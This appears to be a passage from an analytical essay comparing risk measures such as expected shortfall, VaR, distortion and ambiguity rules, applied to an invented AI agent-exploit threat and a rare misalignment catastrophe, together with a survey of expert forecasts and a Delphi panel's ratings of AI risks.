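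In the theory behind λ, however, its value depends on how closely a risk follows the whole market. Threat B would damage nearly every investment at once, whereas Threat A might have little connection with share prices. The two threats would therefore need different values of λ, and markets would provide a separate price for each instead of one curve for both. Pelsser's *On the Applicability of the Wang Transform for Pricing Financial Risks* also shows that the transform does not generally agree with prices that rule out risk-free profits.

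Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens, are closer to Threat B. Wang reports that the one-parameter transform fitted their yields only after he replaced the outer bell curve with a Student *t* distribution, whose fatter tails allow for uncertainty about the probabilities. With λ at 0.25 and five degrees of freedom (the setting that controls how fat the tails are), Threat A would score 113 and Threat B 338. This correction affects the scores far more than λ does. A bond on Threat B itself would also reveal little, since few investors would expect anyone to settle the contract afterwards.

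Pettigrew cites evidence that most people are risk-averse, but in most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich collected, people preferred to accept the risk of a large disaster. An analyst who set *g* from those survey answers would choose a convex curve, and every convex curve ranks Threat A at least as high as Threat B.

Regulators' past decisions are another source of evidence. Under the Dutch nuclear rules, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The square-root distortion fits these rules because a hundredfold cut in probability lowers its weight only tenfold. Squared disutility fits them just as well because it treats ten times as many deaths as a hundred times as bad. We therefore cannot tell from the rules alone whether Dutch regulators dislike risk or think that 100 deaths are much more than ten times as bad as 10. One could ask them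 whether adding the same certain loss to two threats should ever change their order, which squared disutility allows but a distortion measure does not.

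## Ranking when the probabilities are unknown

Every score for Threat B so far depends on the invented probability of 0.005. If nobody knows the real loss distribution for misalignment, it is hard to see how expected loss, expected shortfall or a distortion measure could rank the two threats.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) give a reason to take this view seriously. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot give their probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with advanced AI, people cannot even complete the list, and probabilistic reasoning then "loses much of its meaning". Both situations count as deep uncertainty, as does one in which experts give probabilities but cannot agree on them.

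### The published estimates

Many people have still given probabilities. A large survey put the question to AI researchers in 2023, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analyses 1,321 of the answers. A standing panel of AI experts answered a similar question in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel specifically about misalignment. They also quote results from earlier forecasting tournaments, whose entrants included "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction.

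Individual researchers have given figures too. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from this year. Two older ones appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a halt, so its choice of figures may be biased toward high numbers.

| Who, and where reported | Event | By when | Condition | Probability |
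|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournaments (Saeri and colleagues) | About 800 million deaths or more | 2030 | None | 0.01–0.35% |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Slow AI progress | 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
| The same panel | The same | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 1%; 5%; 10% |
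| Expert panel, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from misalignment | 2030 | No new safeguards | 17% |
| The same panel | The same | 2030 | Practical safeguards | 9% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Kauk) | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Not stated | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (Klainerman) | Extinction | Ten years | None | Over 10% |
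| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI (Klainerman) | Extinction | Not stated | None | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (Klainerman) | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist, 2023 (*An International Agreement*) | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated | None | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (*An International Agreement*) | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | Not stated | None | 10–25% |

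The figures run from 0.01% to 70%, but much of that range comes from differences between the questions. The definition of the event alone can change an answer more than tenfold. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median was 1% or 5%, depending on the scenario. Saeri and colleagues also use a low threshold for harm, so they warn against comparing their figures with the tournaments'.

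Most of these questions also cover more than Threat B. A war fought with AI weapons or a plague designed with AI's help could count as an AI-related catastrophe, though neither requires a misaligned system. Only Saeri and colleagues isolate misalignment, and their threshold includes financial losses that the world would easily survive.

Several rows give no time horizon, so two researchers could both have answered 5% in 2023 even if one had in mind extinction within ten years and the other extinction in two centuries. The invented example uses a probability for a single year, and none of the rows gives one.

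Forecasts that are conditional on a scenario cause a different problem. In the 2026 panel's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. To merge the two sets of forecasts, an analyst needs to know how likely each scenario is. An earlier round of the same project asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later classify the pace of progress under each scenario. These predicted shares can look like scenario probabilities but are not, and the organisers revised their account in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed the difference.

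Estimates depend heavily on who answers. Asked almost the same question as the 2023 researchers, an audience at a Harvard debate on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to small changes in the wording and answer format and to two more years of AI progress.

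The organisers of the researcher survey say in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that even within their survey, answers shift with seemingly unimportant framing choices, so they ask several versions of each question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking the extinction question in this form at all. No expert has a track record that would show whose answer to trust, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as the most important limitation of forecasts of human-level AI.

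More opinions don't necessarily improve an estimate. In November 2026, Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. But the models were probably trained on the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mention surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk doubts that their answers are independent judgements, so the models' agreement may add very little to the views of the people they learned from.

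Some of the disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same question. In 2023, eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI spent two months debating the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The two groups' estimates differed by about 20 percentage points, and neither group's changed much. They also looked for questions about the near future whose answers might bring their estimates closer, and expected the best one to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

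### Pooling two experts

Suppose, in this invented example, that one expert gives Threat B a one-year probability of 0.05% and another gives it 5%. An analyst who wants one number can average the two estimates in two common ways.

- Arithmetic mean: (0.0005 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.02525, so Threat B's expected loss is about 252.
- Geometric mean: √(0.0005 × 0.05) = 0.005, so Threat B's expected loss is 50.

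Threat A's expected loss is 73. Threat B therefore ranks first under the arithmetic mean and second under the geometric mean, though the experts, losses and risk measure are the same in both cases.

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) uses the geometric mean. Four of its members put the chance of a third world war at 10%, 10%, 40% and 12%, which the group pooled to 15%. The arithmetic mean would have been 18%, so the choice of mean made little difference. It matters more for Threat B because the two experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100.

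If one of the two experts is right and the analyst cannot tell which, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, and each guess is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. It also has an advantage when new evidence arrives, provided the analyst pools odds instead of probabilities. If a discovery doubles each expert's odds, the pooled odds double as well, which is not generally true when the analyst takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Pooling odds changes Threat B's expected loss only from 50 to 51.

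But the geometric mean is awkward for rare catastrophes. A single expert who answers 0% makes the pooled probability 0, and some researchers in the 2023 survey did. Splitting a threat into parts can also change the total. Suppose the catastrophe can happen in two ways, to which one expert gives 0.04% and 0.01% and the other gives 1% and 4%. The geometric mean of their totals, 0.05% and 5%, is 0.5%, but the geometric mean for each way is 0.2%, which adds up to only 0.4%. The arithmetic mean gives the same total whether or not the threat is split.

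Expected shortfall at 95% would rank Threat B first under both means, since both are above its break-even probability of 0.18%. But the cautious expert's estimate of 0.05% is below it, so even under expected shortfall the ranking depends on which expert the analyst believes.

### Keeping the whole range

An analyst can keep all the estimates instead of pooling them, and score each threat by its highest expected loss across them. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility rule, and coherent risk measures take the same form. Threat B's expected loss is between 5 and 500, so it scores 500 and ranks first.

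Expected shortfall therefore already guards against a set of models, but the set may be the wrong one. At the 95% level, it covers only models that make the catastrophe up to 20 times as likely as the analyst's own model. If the analyst starts from the cautious expert's 0.05%, the set reaches only 1%, short of the other expert's 5%. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in software that must avoid rare, serious mistakes, such as a fatal choice of treatment. It argues that expected shortfall protects against bad luck under a given distribution, and that a separate set of plausible distributions has to protect against having the wrong one. With both layers, Threat B's score at the 95% level ranges from 100 to a worst case of 10,000, while Threat A still scores 360.

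Maxmin can seem too gloomy, because it puts all the weight on the most pessimistic expert. The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a gentler rule in 2005, the smooth ambiguity model. The analyst gives each expert's model a weight *wᵢ*, computes the expected loss E*ᵢ*[*L*] under each, and combines them as

score = φ⁻¹(Σ *wᵢ* φ(E*ᵢ*[*L*])).

The function φ represents the analyst's attitude to not knowing which model is right. If φ is a straight line, the score is the ordinary average. If φ curves upwards, high expected losses count for more. With equal weights and φ(*x*) = *x*², Threat B scores √((5² + 500²) / 2), or about 354. Threat A scores 73, which is the expected loss both experts give it.

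If φ is a logarithm, Threat B scores √(5 × 500) = 50, as it did with the geometric mean. A logarithm curves the other way and describes someone who likes ambiguity. Threat B would score 252 if both experts said 2.525%, but it scores 50 when they disagree around that average. Pooling with the geometric mean has the same effect on the ranking, even if it is meant only to estimate a probability and not to express an attitude to ambiguity. Few people would choose to worry less about a catastrophe because experts disagree about it.

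The table shows how much weight the 5% expert needs under each rule before Threat B ranks first.

| Rule | Threat B's score with equal weights | Weight needed on the 5% expert |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 50 | 58% |
| Arithmetic mean | 252 | 14% |
| Smooth ambiguity, φ(*x*) = *x*² | 354 | 2% |
| Maxmin | 500 | Any, if the analyst admits the expert at all |

### Which models to admit

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of worst-case rules. Under maxmin, adding 99 experts who all said 0.05% would not change Threat B's score of 500, but leaving out the one expert who said 5% would cut it to 5. The ranking therefore depends on which experts the analyst includes, and the range of published opinion has no obvious cutoff. Including someone who gave a one-year probability of 70% would raise Threat B's score to 7,000.

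Pessimists about agent exploits can do the same. Suppose one thinks Threat A's losses might all be ten times those in the table of losses. If the analyst admits that model, Threat A's worst expected loss is 730, and it ranks above Threat B again. In effect, maxmin ranks each threat by the most pessimistic model that anyone has persuaded the analyst to include.

With enough data, analysts can use evidence to decide which distributions to admit. Löhr and colleagues admit a distribution if it fits the nearby training examples at least α times as well as the best-fitting distribution does, where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. The set of admitted distributions shrinks as the number of examples grows. With no relevant examples, their formula admits every distribution, and the rule reduces to ranking by the largest possible loss.

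One might use the past 20 years without a catastrophe as evidence about Threat B. If the yearly probability were *q*, the chance of 20 such years in a row would be (1 − *q*)²⁰. The best-fitting value of *q* is 0, and with α at 0.05 the set includes every value up to about 14%. That set is even wider than the experts' range and puts Threat B's worst expected loss at about 1,400. This method also assumes that the record of AI systems over the past 20 years is relevant to next year's systems.

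### Robust decision making

Another response is to compare actions instead of ranking the threats. In robust decision making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy, analysts test each plan against many models of the future. They look for the conditions in which a plan fails and revise it. They prefer plans that do tolerably well across all the models to a plan that is best under one.

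Suppose a security budget could halve Threat A's losses or halve Threat B's probability. If the first dollars spent on each threat do the most good, splitting the budget might cut A's losses and B's probability by 30% each. The table gives the expected loss each plan would prevent.

| Plan | If B's probability is 0.05% | If B's probability is 5% | Lowest share of the best plan's result |
|---|---|---|---|
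| All on Threat A | 36.5 | 36.5 | 15% |
| All on Threat B | 2.5 | 250 | 7% |
| Split | 23.4 | 171.9 | 64% |

The split is the only plan that does reasonably well under both experts' probabilities, though it is not the best under either. This result is also less sensitive than maxmin's ranking to changes in the set of experts. The split prevents at least 60% as much loss as the better of the other two plans, whatever probability an expert gives Threat B.

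The analyst still has to define "tolerably well", and the definition can change which plan is chosen. If the analyst minimises the largest shortfall in dollars instead of as a share, spending everything on Threat B is best, because it falls at most 34 short of the best plan, while the split can fall 78 short. The numbers also depend on the assumption that half the money buys more than half the protection. If a single breakthrough in alignment would take the whole budget, splitting it might achieve nothing against Threat B.

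### Events nobody has imagined

Both experts agree on what the catastrophe is, but a list of possible catastrophes may leave out the one that happens. When the Samotsvety forecasters listed possible catastrophes for civilisation, one of them said that causes they had not thought of were among their most probable sources of catastrophe. Another comment was that Bayesian reasoning, which updates the probabilities of listed hypotheses, fails when the correct one is not on the list.

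Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They propose "dark speculation", a procedure for imagining events in the third group and then quantifying them. They take the idea from a yearly exercise in which the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional terrorist attack. One year, the attack was a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday at 11 a.m.

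For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story of who does what at each step. Underwriters, who estimate risks for insurers, would then judge how likely the story is to happen over a stated period and how much it would cost. The agency would add their figures to the estimates for events that have already happened, publish the result and write the next story.

The running total is an expected loss. It adds one part for observed events and one for imagined events, each calculated as how often the events happen times their average loss. An analyst who relies only on past events misses the imagined part, except for the share π that they notice anyway. In the invented example, all of Threat B's expected loss is in the imagined part, so the analyst underestimates the total by 50 if π is 0 and by 25 if π is one half.

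Carpenter and colleagues insist on keeping the writers apart from the underwriters. A frightening story can make its own ending seem likely, and a regulator who believed it might ban a technology for no good reason. They call this "hyperanxiety". Underwriters who didn't write the story can more easily judge that it would almost never happen. But Carpenter and colleagues concede that if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, an analyst who never speculated might come closer to the truth.

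This procedure would suit agent exploits, since an underwriter can check the steps in a story about a hijacked payment agent against real cases. The worked AI example in *Dark Speculation*, a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent, is also misuse by a person. A story about misalignment would have to specify what a system much more capable than today's would want and do. Underwriters have no claims history for that, and they won't have a catastrophe to correct their guesses against. The mathematical model assumes that their errors about the size of a loss average out to zero, which is hard to believe if they all read the same stories.

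The total also omits catastrophes nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues worry that people who speculate diligently may forget this. Each new kind of catastrophe the writers imagine can raise the total, so a threat could climb the ranking just because more people wrote stories about it. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite. Two underwriters could still give 0.05% and 5% for the same story, and the analyst would face the pooling problem again. The stories may be the most useful product of the procedure, because a detailed sequence of steps shows where somebody could interrupt it.

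### Declining to give a tail figure

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, recommends that an organisation report VaR or expected shortfall only if it has a defensible loss distribution. Otherwise it should report stress scenarios and bounds, so that "no tail figure is invented". A stress scenario describes a severe but plausible event, lists its assumptions and states the loss, without giving a probability.

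Under this rule, an insurer with good records could report an expected shortfall of 360 for Threat A. For Threat B, it would report that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 with unknown probability. (The insurer should check the formula even for Threat A, because Srivastava defines expected shortfall by the shortcut that gave 280.) These two reports cannot be ranked. Srivastava would accept this, because the method deliberately produces no overall risk score. Srivastava also requires that an unresolved risk never count as safe, so the report must give an upper bound for the remaining risk or state that it is unknown, rather than omit it as if it were zero.

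Bounds can be informative when tests are easy to repeat. If a safeguard passes 299 independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If two safeguards fail 10% and 20% of the time and nobody knows whether their failures are linked, they will fail together between 0% and 10% of the time. Multiplying the two rates to get 2% is valid only if the failures are independent.

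By the same arithmetic, it would take 409 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that Threat B's yearly probability is below 0.73%, the level at which it ties with Threat A under expected loss. That probability would also have to stay constant throughout. Srivastava, an independent researcher, says nobody has tested whether R-BED improves decisions.

Other industries also treat their worst events separately. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine probability estimates for most risks with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. Touzet and colleagues want the same for advanced AI but acknowledge that developers cannot yet give such guarantees, because nobody designs the inner workings of today's models by hand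 or fully understands them.

Organisations have to divide their budgets even while the probabilities are unknown. Defenders of probabilities will point out that a budget implies one. Suppose a dollar of defence reduces the expected loss from either threat by the same percentage. An organisation that cares about expected loss and spends the dollar on agent exploits is acting as if the catastrophe had a yearly probability below 0.73%, even if it reports the probability as unknown.

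## When the choice of measure reverses the ranking

Under expected loss, the two invented threats tie when the catastrophe has a yearly probability of 0.73%. Each measure has its own break-even probability and ranks Threat B first only if the catastrophe is more likely than that. The table lists the scores from the earlier sections alongside the break-even probabilities, from highest to lowest. Scores are comparable only within a row.

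| Measure | Threat A | Threat B | Ranks first | B's break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 95% | 200 | 0 | A | 5% |
| Ignore the worst 1% | 64 | 0 | A | 1.63% |
| Expected loss | 73 | 50 | A | 0.73% |
| Entropic, *θ* = 0.0001 | 74 | 86 | B | 0.43% |
| Half expected loss, half ES at 95% | 216.5 | 525 | B | 0.21% |
| ES at 95% | 360 | 1,000 | B | 0.18% |
| ES at 99% | 1,000 | 5,000 | B | 0.10% |
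| Wang transform, λ = 1 | 182 | 575 | B | 0.10% |
| Square-root distortion | 177 | 707 | B | 0.03% |
| Squared disutility | 15,850 | 500,000 | B | 0.016% |
| Largest possible loss | 1,000 | 10,000 | B | Anything above 0 |

Threat B ranks second in the top three rows and first in all the others because its invented probability is 0.5%. At 0.15%, expected loss and ES at 95% would both rank Threat A first, while ES at 99% would rank Threat B first. For ES at 99% and above, the break-even probability is a tenth of the share of cases in the tail, so ES at 99.9% would rank Threat B first at any probability above 0.01%.

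### Disagreement about measures and about probabilities

Deciding which of the two invented experts from the discussion of unknown probabilities to believe would do more to settle the ranking than choosing a measure. Their estimates, 0.05% and 5%, differ by a factor of 100, while switching from expected loss to the square-root distortion lowers the break-even probability by a factor of about 23. If 5% is right, Threat B ranks first under every measure in the table except VaR at 95%. If 0.05% is right, Threat A ranks first under every measure except those in the last three rows.

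The ranking depends on the measure if the plausible probabilities lie between the break-even values, as some published forecasts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave 1% and 5% for 2050, or about 0.04% and 0.2% a year if spread evenly. At 0.04%, the square root ranks Threat B first but ES at 95% does not. At 0.2%, ES at 95% also ranks Threat B first, while expected loss still ranks Threat A first.

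Saeri and colleagues' panel gave misalignment a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or roughly 3.7% a year if the risk is the same each year. At that rate, Threat B would rank first under every measure in the table except VaR at 95%. But the rate is too high for Threat B, because the panel counted much smaller losses as catastrophes. Assuming a constant annual risk is also crude for a technology changing so fast.

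### How much caution it takes

Most of the measures have an adjustable setting, and at one value of that setting they equal expected loss. The next table shows how far the setting has to move from that value before Threat B ranks first. To make that setting easier to interpret, the last column gives the certain loss that, at that setting, is exactly as bad as an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. Under expected loss, this figure is 50.

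| Setting | Expected loss | Threat B ranks first | Certain loss as bad as the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of ES | 0% | Above 46% | 93 |
| Exponent *k* in Buchak's *r*(*p*) = *pᵏ* | 1 | Above 1.82 | 72 |
| λ in the Wang transform | 0 | Above 0.18 | 57 |
| Power β in the distortion *s*^β | 1 | Below 0.91 | 53 |
| Power γ in the disutility function | 1 | Above 1.08 | 53 |
| Weight on ES at 95%, the rest on expected loss | 0 | Above 3.5% | 52 |
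| *θ* in the entropic measure | Near 0 | Above 0.000073 | 50 |

The 46% threshold for ES comes from the losses in Threat A's ordinary years. Each 1% of cases that ES leaves out removes 0.5 from the 73 that Threat A contributes to expected loss and nothing from Threat B's 50. When ES leaves out 46% of cases, Threat A's contribution falls by 23 to 50, which equals Threat B's.

The last column shows that "a little risk aversion" doesn't determine the ranking. An organisation that would accept a sure loss of 60 to avoid the coin toss could represent that attitude with a Wang transform (λ = 0.25), a distortion (β = 0.74) or a disutility function (γ = 1.36), all of which rank Threat B first. ES at a level of 17% and Buchak's rule with *k* = 1.32 represent the same attitude but rank Threat A first.

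The coin toss shows how much extra weight the organisation gives to a 50% chance, but the ranking depends mostly on the weight it gives to a 1-in-200 chance. The families of measures extend the same coin-toss answer to rare losses in different ways. ES at a level of 17% multiplies the weight of every chance up to 83% by 1.2, while the distortion with β at 0.74 multiplies the weight of a 50% chance by 1.2 and that of a 1-in-200 chance by 4. To choose a measure from people's preferences, an analyst would have to ask them about rare losses directly, and answers to such questions are less stable.

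### When no coherent measure can reverse the ranking

Sometimes the choice of coherent measure doesn't affect the ranking. By Kusuoka's theorem, every coherent measure that depends only on the loss distribution can be built from ES at different levels. So if one threat's ES is at least as high as another's at every level from 0 upwards, that threat scores at least as high on every such measure.

The table applies the test to the invented threats, and then again with Threat B's probability doubled to 1%.

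| Level of ES | Threat A | Threat B at 0.5% | Threat B at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (expected loss) | 73 | 50 | 100 |
| 40% | 88 | 83 | 167 |
| 50% | 96 | 100 | 200 |
| 95% | 360 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

With the original probability, the order changes between the 40% and 50% levels, so coherent measures can give different rankings. When the probability is 1%, Threat B ranks higher at every level, so no coherent measure based on the loss distribution can rank Threat A first.

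The disagreement ends at 0.73%, the break-even probability under expected loss. All of Threat B's expected loss comes from its rarest cases, so leaving out milder cases can only raise its rank relative to Threat A. So if Threat B ranks higher at level 0, which is expected loss, it ranks higher at every other level. People who put the probability above 0.73% can skip the argument about coherent measures.

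Threat A can never rank above Threat B by this test, however unlikely the catastrophe is. At a high enough level, ES depends only on the very worst cases, where Threat B causes a loss of 10,000 and Threat A a loss of 1,000. So anyone who wants to rank agent exploits first has to defend a particular measure, such as expected loss, or argue that the most extreme levels should have little or no weight. That may well be reasonable if the catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion probability, but it doesn't follow from coherence.

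The same condition guarantees agreement among all expected-disutility rankings in which each extra dollar lost is at least as bad as the one before. That includes the entropic measure, although it isn't coherent. The guarantee doesn't cover VaR, disutility functions with a ceiling, or the rule that ignores the worst 1%. For instance, if Threat B has a probability of 1%, its VaR at 95% is still 0.

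### What 272 experts ranked highest

Saeri and colleagues collected data that can be used to compare measures on real AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The panel went through three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

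For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody adds AI-specific safeguards and once assuming that people add practical, cost-effective ones. The levels cover ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy. The two kinds that are easiest to compare are listed below.

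| Level | Financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Under $10,000 | Minor injuries at most |
| 2, minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Worse injuries, no deaths |
| 3, substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties |
| 4, severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Up to 1 million deaths |
| 5, catastrophic | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Over 1 million deaths |

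The study ranks the most severe risks by mean rating. These are the top five without new safeguards, with 95% intervals for the chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
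| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

Misalignment, which is missing from this list, ranks below false information by mean severity but above it by chance of catastrophe, which is 17% for misalignment. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, sorts the risks by chance of catastrophe by default and lets the viewer switch to mean severity. The intervals are wide enough that either order could be wrong.

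The category closest to agent exploits is AI security vulnerabilities, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines as exploitable weaknesses in AI systems, software toolchains and hardware that lead to unauthorised access, data breaches or unsafe behaviour. It isn't among the top five either, so its mean severity is no higher than 3.44. Saeri and colleagues put all 24 risks above a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with practical safeguards, and five stayed above 10%. AI security vulnerabilities is not one of those five, so its chance is between 5% and 10%. The figure for misalignment is 9%, so the two could be almost equal, or misalignment could be nearly twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

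An exact figure for security vulnerabilities would still not cover all of Threat A. Attacks that people carry out with AI agents belong under weapons and cyberattacks, a category that also includes biological and autonomous weapons, and some belong under fraud. Adding the categories' probabilities together wouldn't help. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns that the categories overlap and that their probabilities should not be combined into one figure.

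### What averaging a five-point scale does

Each step on the severity scale multiplies the financial loss by about a hundred, and the last step by more, but the mean rating treats all the steps as equal. Suppose a typical minor harm costs $100,000, a typical severe one $1 billion and a typical catastrophe $1 trillion. Moving one percentage point of probability up any one step raises the mean rating by 0.01. The expected loss rises by about $1,000 if the move is from negligible to minor, and by about $10 billion if it is from severe to catastrophic.

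Averaging the ratings is therefore roughly like averaging the logarithm of the loss. Each additional dollar lost adds much less disutility than the one before, which is the reverse of catastrophe aversion. Saeri and colleagues needed a common scale to compare money with deaths and lost rights, and a scale with hundredfold steps is sensible for collecting such judgements, but averaging the ratings is a poor way to rank threats by expected harm.

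The ranking of false information and misalignment can depend on the average cost of a catastrophe. Even if every non-catastrophic outcome of false information cost $10 billion, the top of the severe level, those outcomes would add only $8.7 billion to its expected loss. If catastrophes from both risks cost the same on average, misalignment would have the higher expected loss once that average exceeded about $210 billion, which is near the bottom of the catastrophic range. This calculation assumes the panel's mean probabilities are accurate and counts only financial losses.

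Converting the invented threats to the scale has a larger effect. Threat A's usual loss of $50 billion falls in a gap that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge between the scale's severe and catastrophic levels. If we count it as severe, Threat A has a 90% chance of a rating of 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. Threat B has a 99.5% chance of a 1 and a 0.5% chance of a 5. The mean rating is 4.1 for Threat A and 1.02 for Threat B, and the ES at 95% is 5 for Threat A and 1.4 for Threat B.

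Threat A is now at least as likely as Threat B to reach every level of the scale, so every reasonable measure of the ratings ranks Threat A first. Expected loss and ES now give the same ranking because the scale assigns a 5 to both a $200 billion loss and a $10 trillion loss. An analyst who started from the ratings would see no sign that the choice of measure mattered.

Using ES on the panel's ratings does not recover the missing information. At the 90% level, any risk with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe scores exactly 5. Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks do, so they tie for first place. At 95%, all 24 tie with or without safeguards, although the experts thought safeguards would roughly halve misalignment's chance of catastrophe. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe does separate these risks, but it counts a catastrophe that kills 2 million people the same as one that kills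 everyone.

Splitting the top level would help, as would asking separately for the size of the loss. The thresholds between levels matter too, and Saeri and colleagues note that small changes in them could move individual risks across the 10% line. They first set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test, partly because some AI risks may already do more than $10 billion of damage a year.

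The averages also hide disagreement between experts, which was greatest about the chance of catastrophe. Some experts commented that misalignment was unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others thought it implausible with current designs. A mean of 17% could result from most experts giving a low figure and a few giving a very high one. As in the example of the two invented experts, a measure that raises a threat's score when experts disagree might rank misalignment higher than the mean does.

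The ranking changed again when all 272 experts could name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth, although it was only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns that the severity scale doesn't measure, or that some risks outside their own fields came to mind more easily.

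### Bad outcomes and wasted effort

So far, more risk aversion has usually meant more concern about Threat B. It can have the opposite effect if people are averse to the risk that their own efforts achieve nothing. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities compared charitable causes under several kinds of risk aversion. It found that aversion to the worst outcomes for the world strengthened the case for preventing existential catastrophe, while aversion to making no difference weakened it, because most money spent on preventing a rare catastrophe doesn't end up preventing one. Campaigns to get hens out of cages did well under nearly every attitude to risk.

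The same split appears in the invented example, where the security budget can halve either Threat A's losses or Threat B's probability. If the organisation uses Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*², it can apply the rule to the world's total loss from both threats, or only to the loss its own spending prevents.

| | Halve A's losses | Halve B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss prevented | 36.5 | 25 |
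| Reduction in the risk-weighted score of the total loss | 47.1 | 49.7 |
| Risk-weighted score of the loss prevented | 25.8 | 0.06 |

Halving Threat B's probability is slightly better if the organisation is risk-averse about what happens to the world. If it is equally risk-averse about what it achieves itself, halving Threat A's losses is about 400 times as good. Halving A's losses is certain to save at least 25, while halving B's probability has a 1-in-400 chance of saving 10,000 and otherwise saves nothing. Both rankings use the same risk function, so knowing how risk-averse an organisation is does not tell us which threat it should put first.

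Caution about one's own achievements is hard to defend as a way of ranking threats to the public, since the people who suffer a loss don't care which organisation could have prevented it. It can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose Threat B's probability were 1%, and halving it would prevent an average loss of 50. The organisation would still choose to halve Threat A's losses, because that option scores 25.8 on its measure and halving Threat B's probability scores only 0.25.

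If 10,000 organisations each faced an independent pair of such threats and all chose this way, they would prevent losses of about 365,000 in total. If they all reduced the chance of catastrophe instead, the expected total would be about 500,000, and they would very probably prevent more losses. This objection is less decisive for a single global catastrophe, because there are no independent cases across which successes and failures could average out.

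## What fat tails do to each measure

The tables for the invented threats stop at losses of 1,000 and 10,000. Real threats have no listed maximum, and the largest loss on record may be far below the largest future loss. This matters most when losses become rarer only slowly as they grow. The distribution then has a fat tail, and some of the measures compared so far stop giving usable scores.

### The tail index

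The usual model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. If *m* is the smallest possible loss, then

P(*L* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)*ᵃ* for *x* ≥ *m*.

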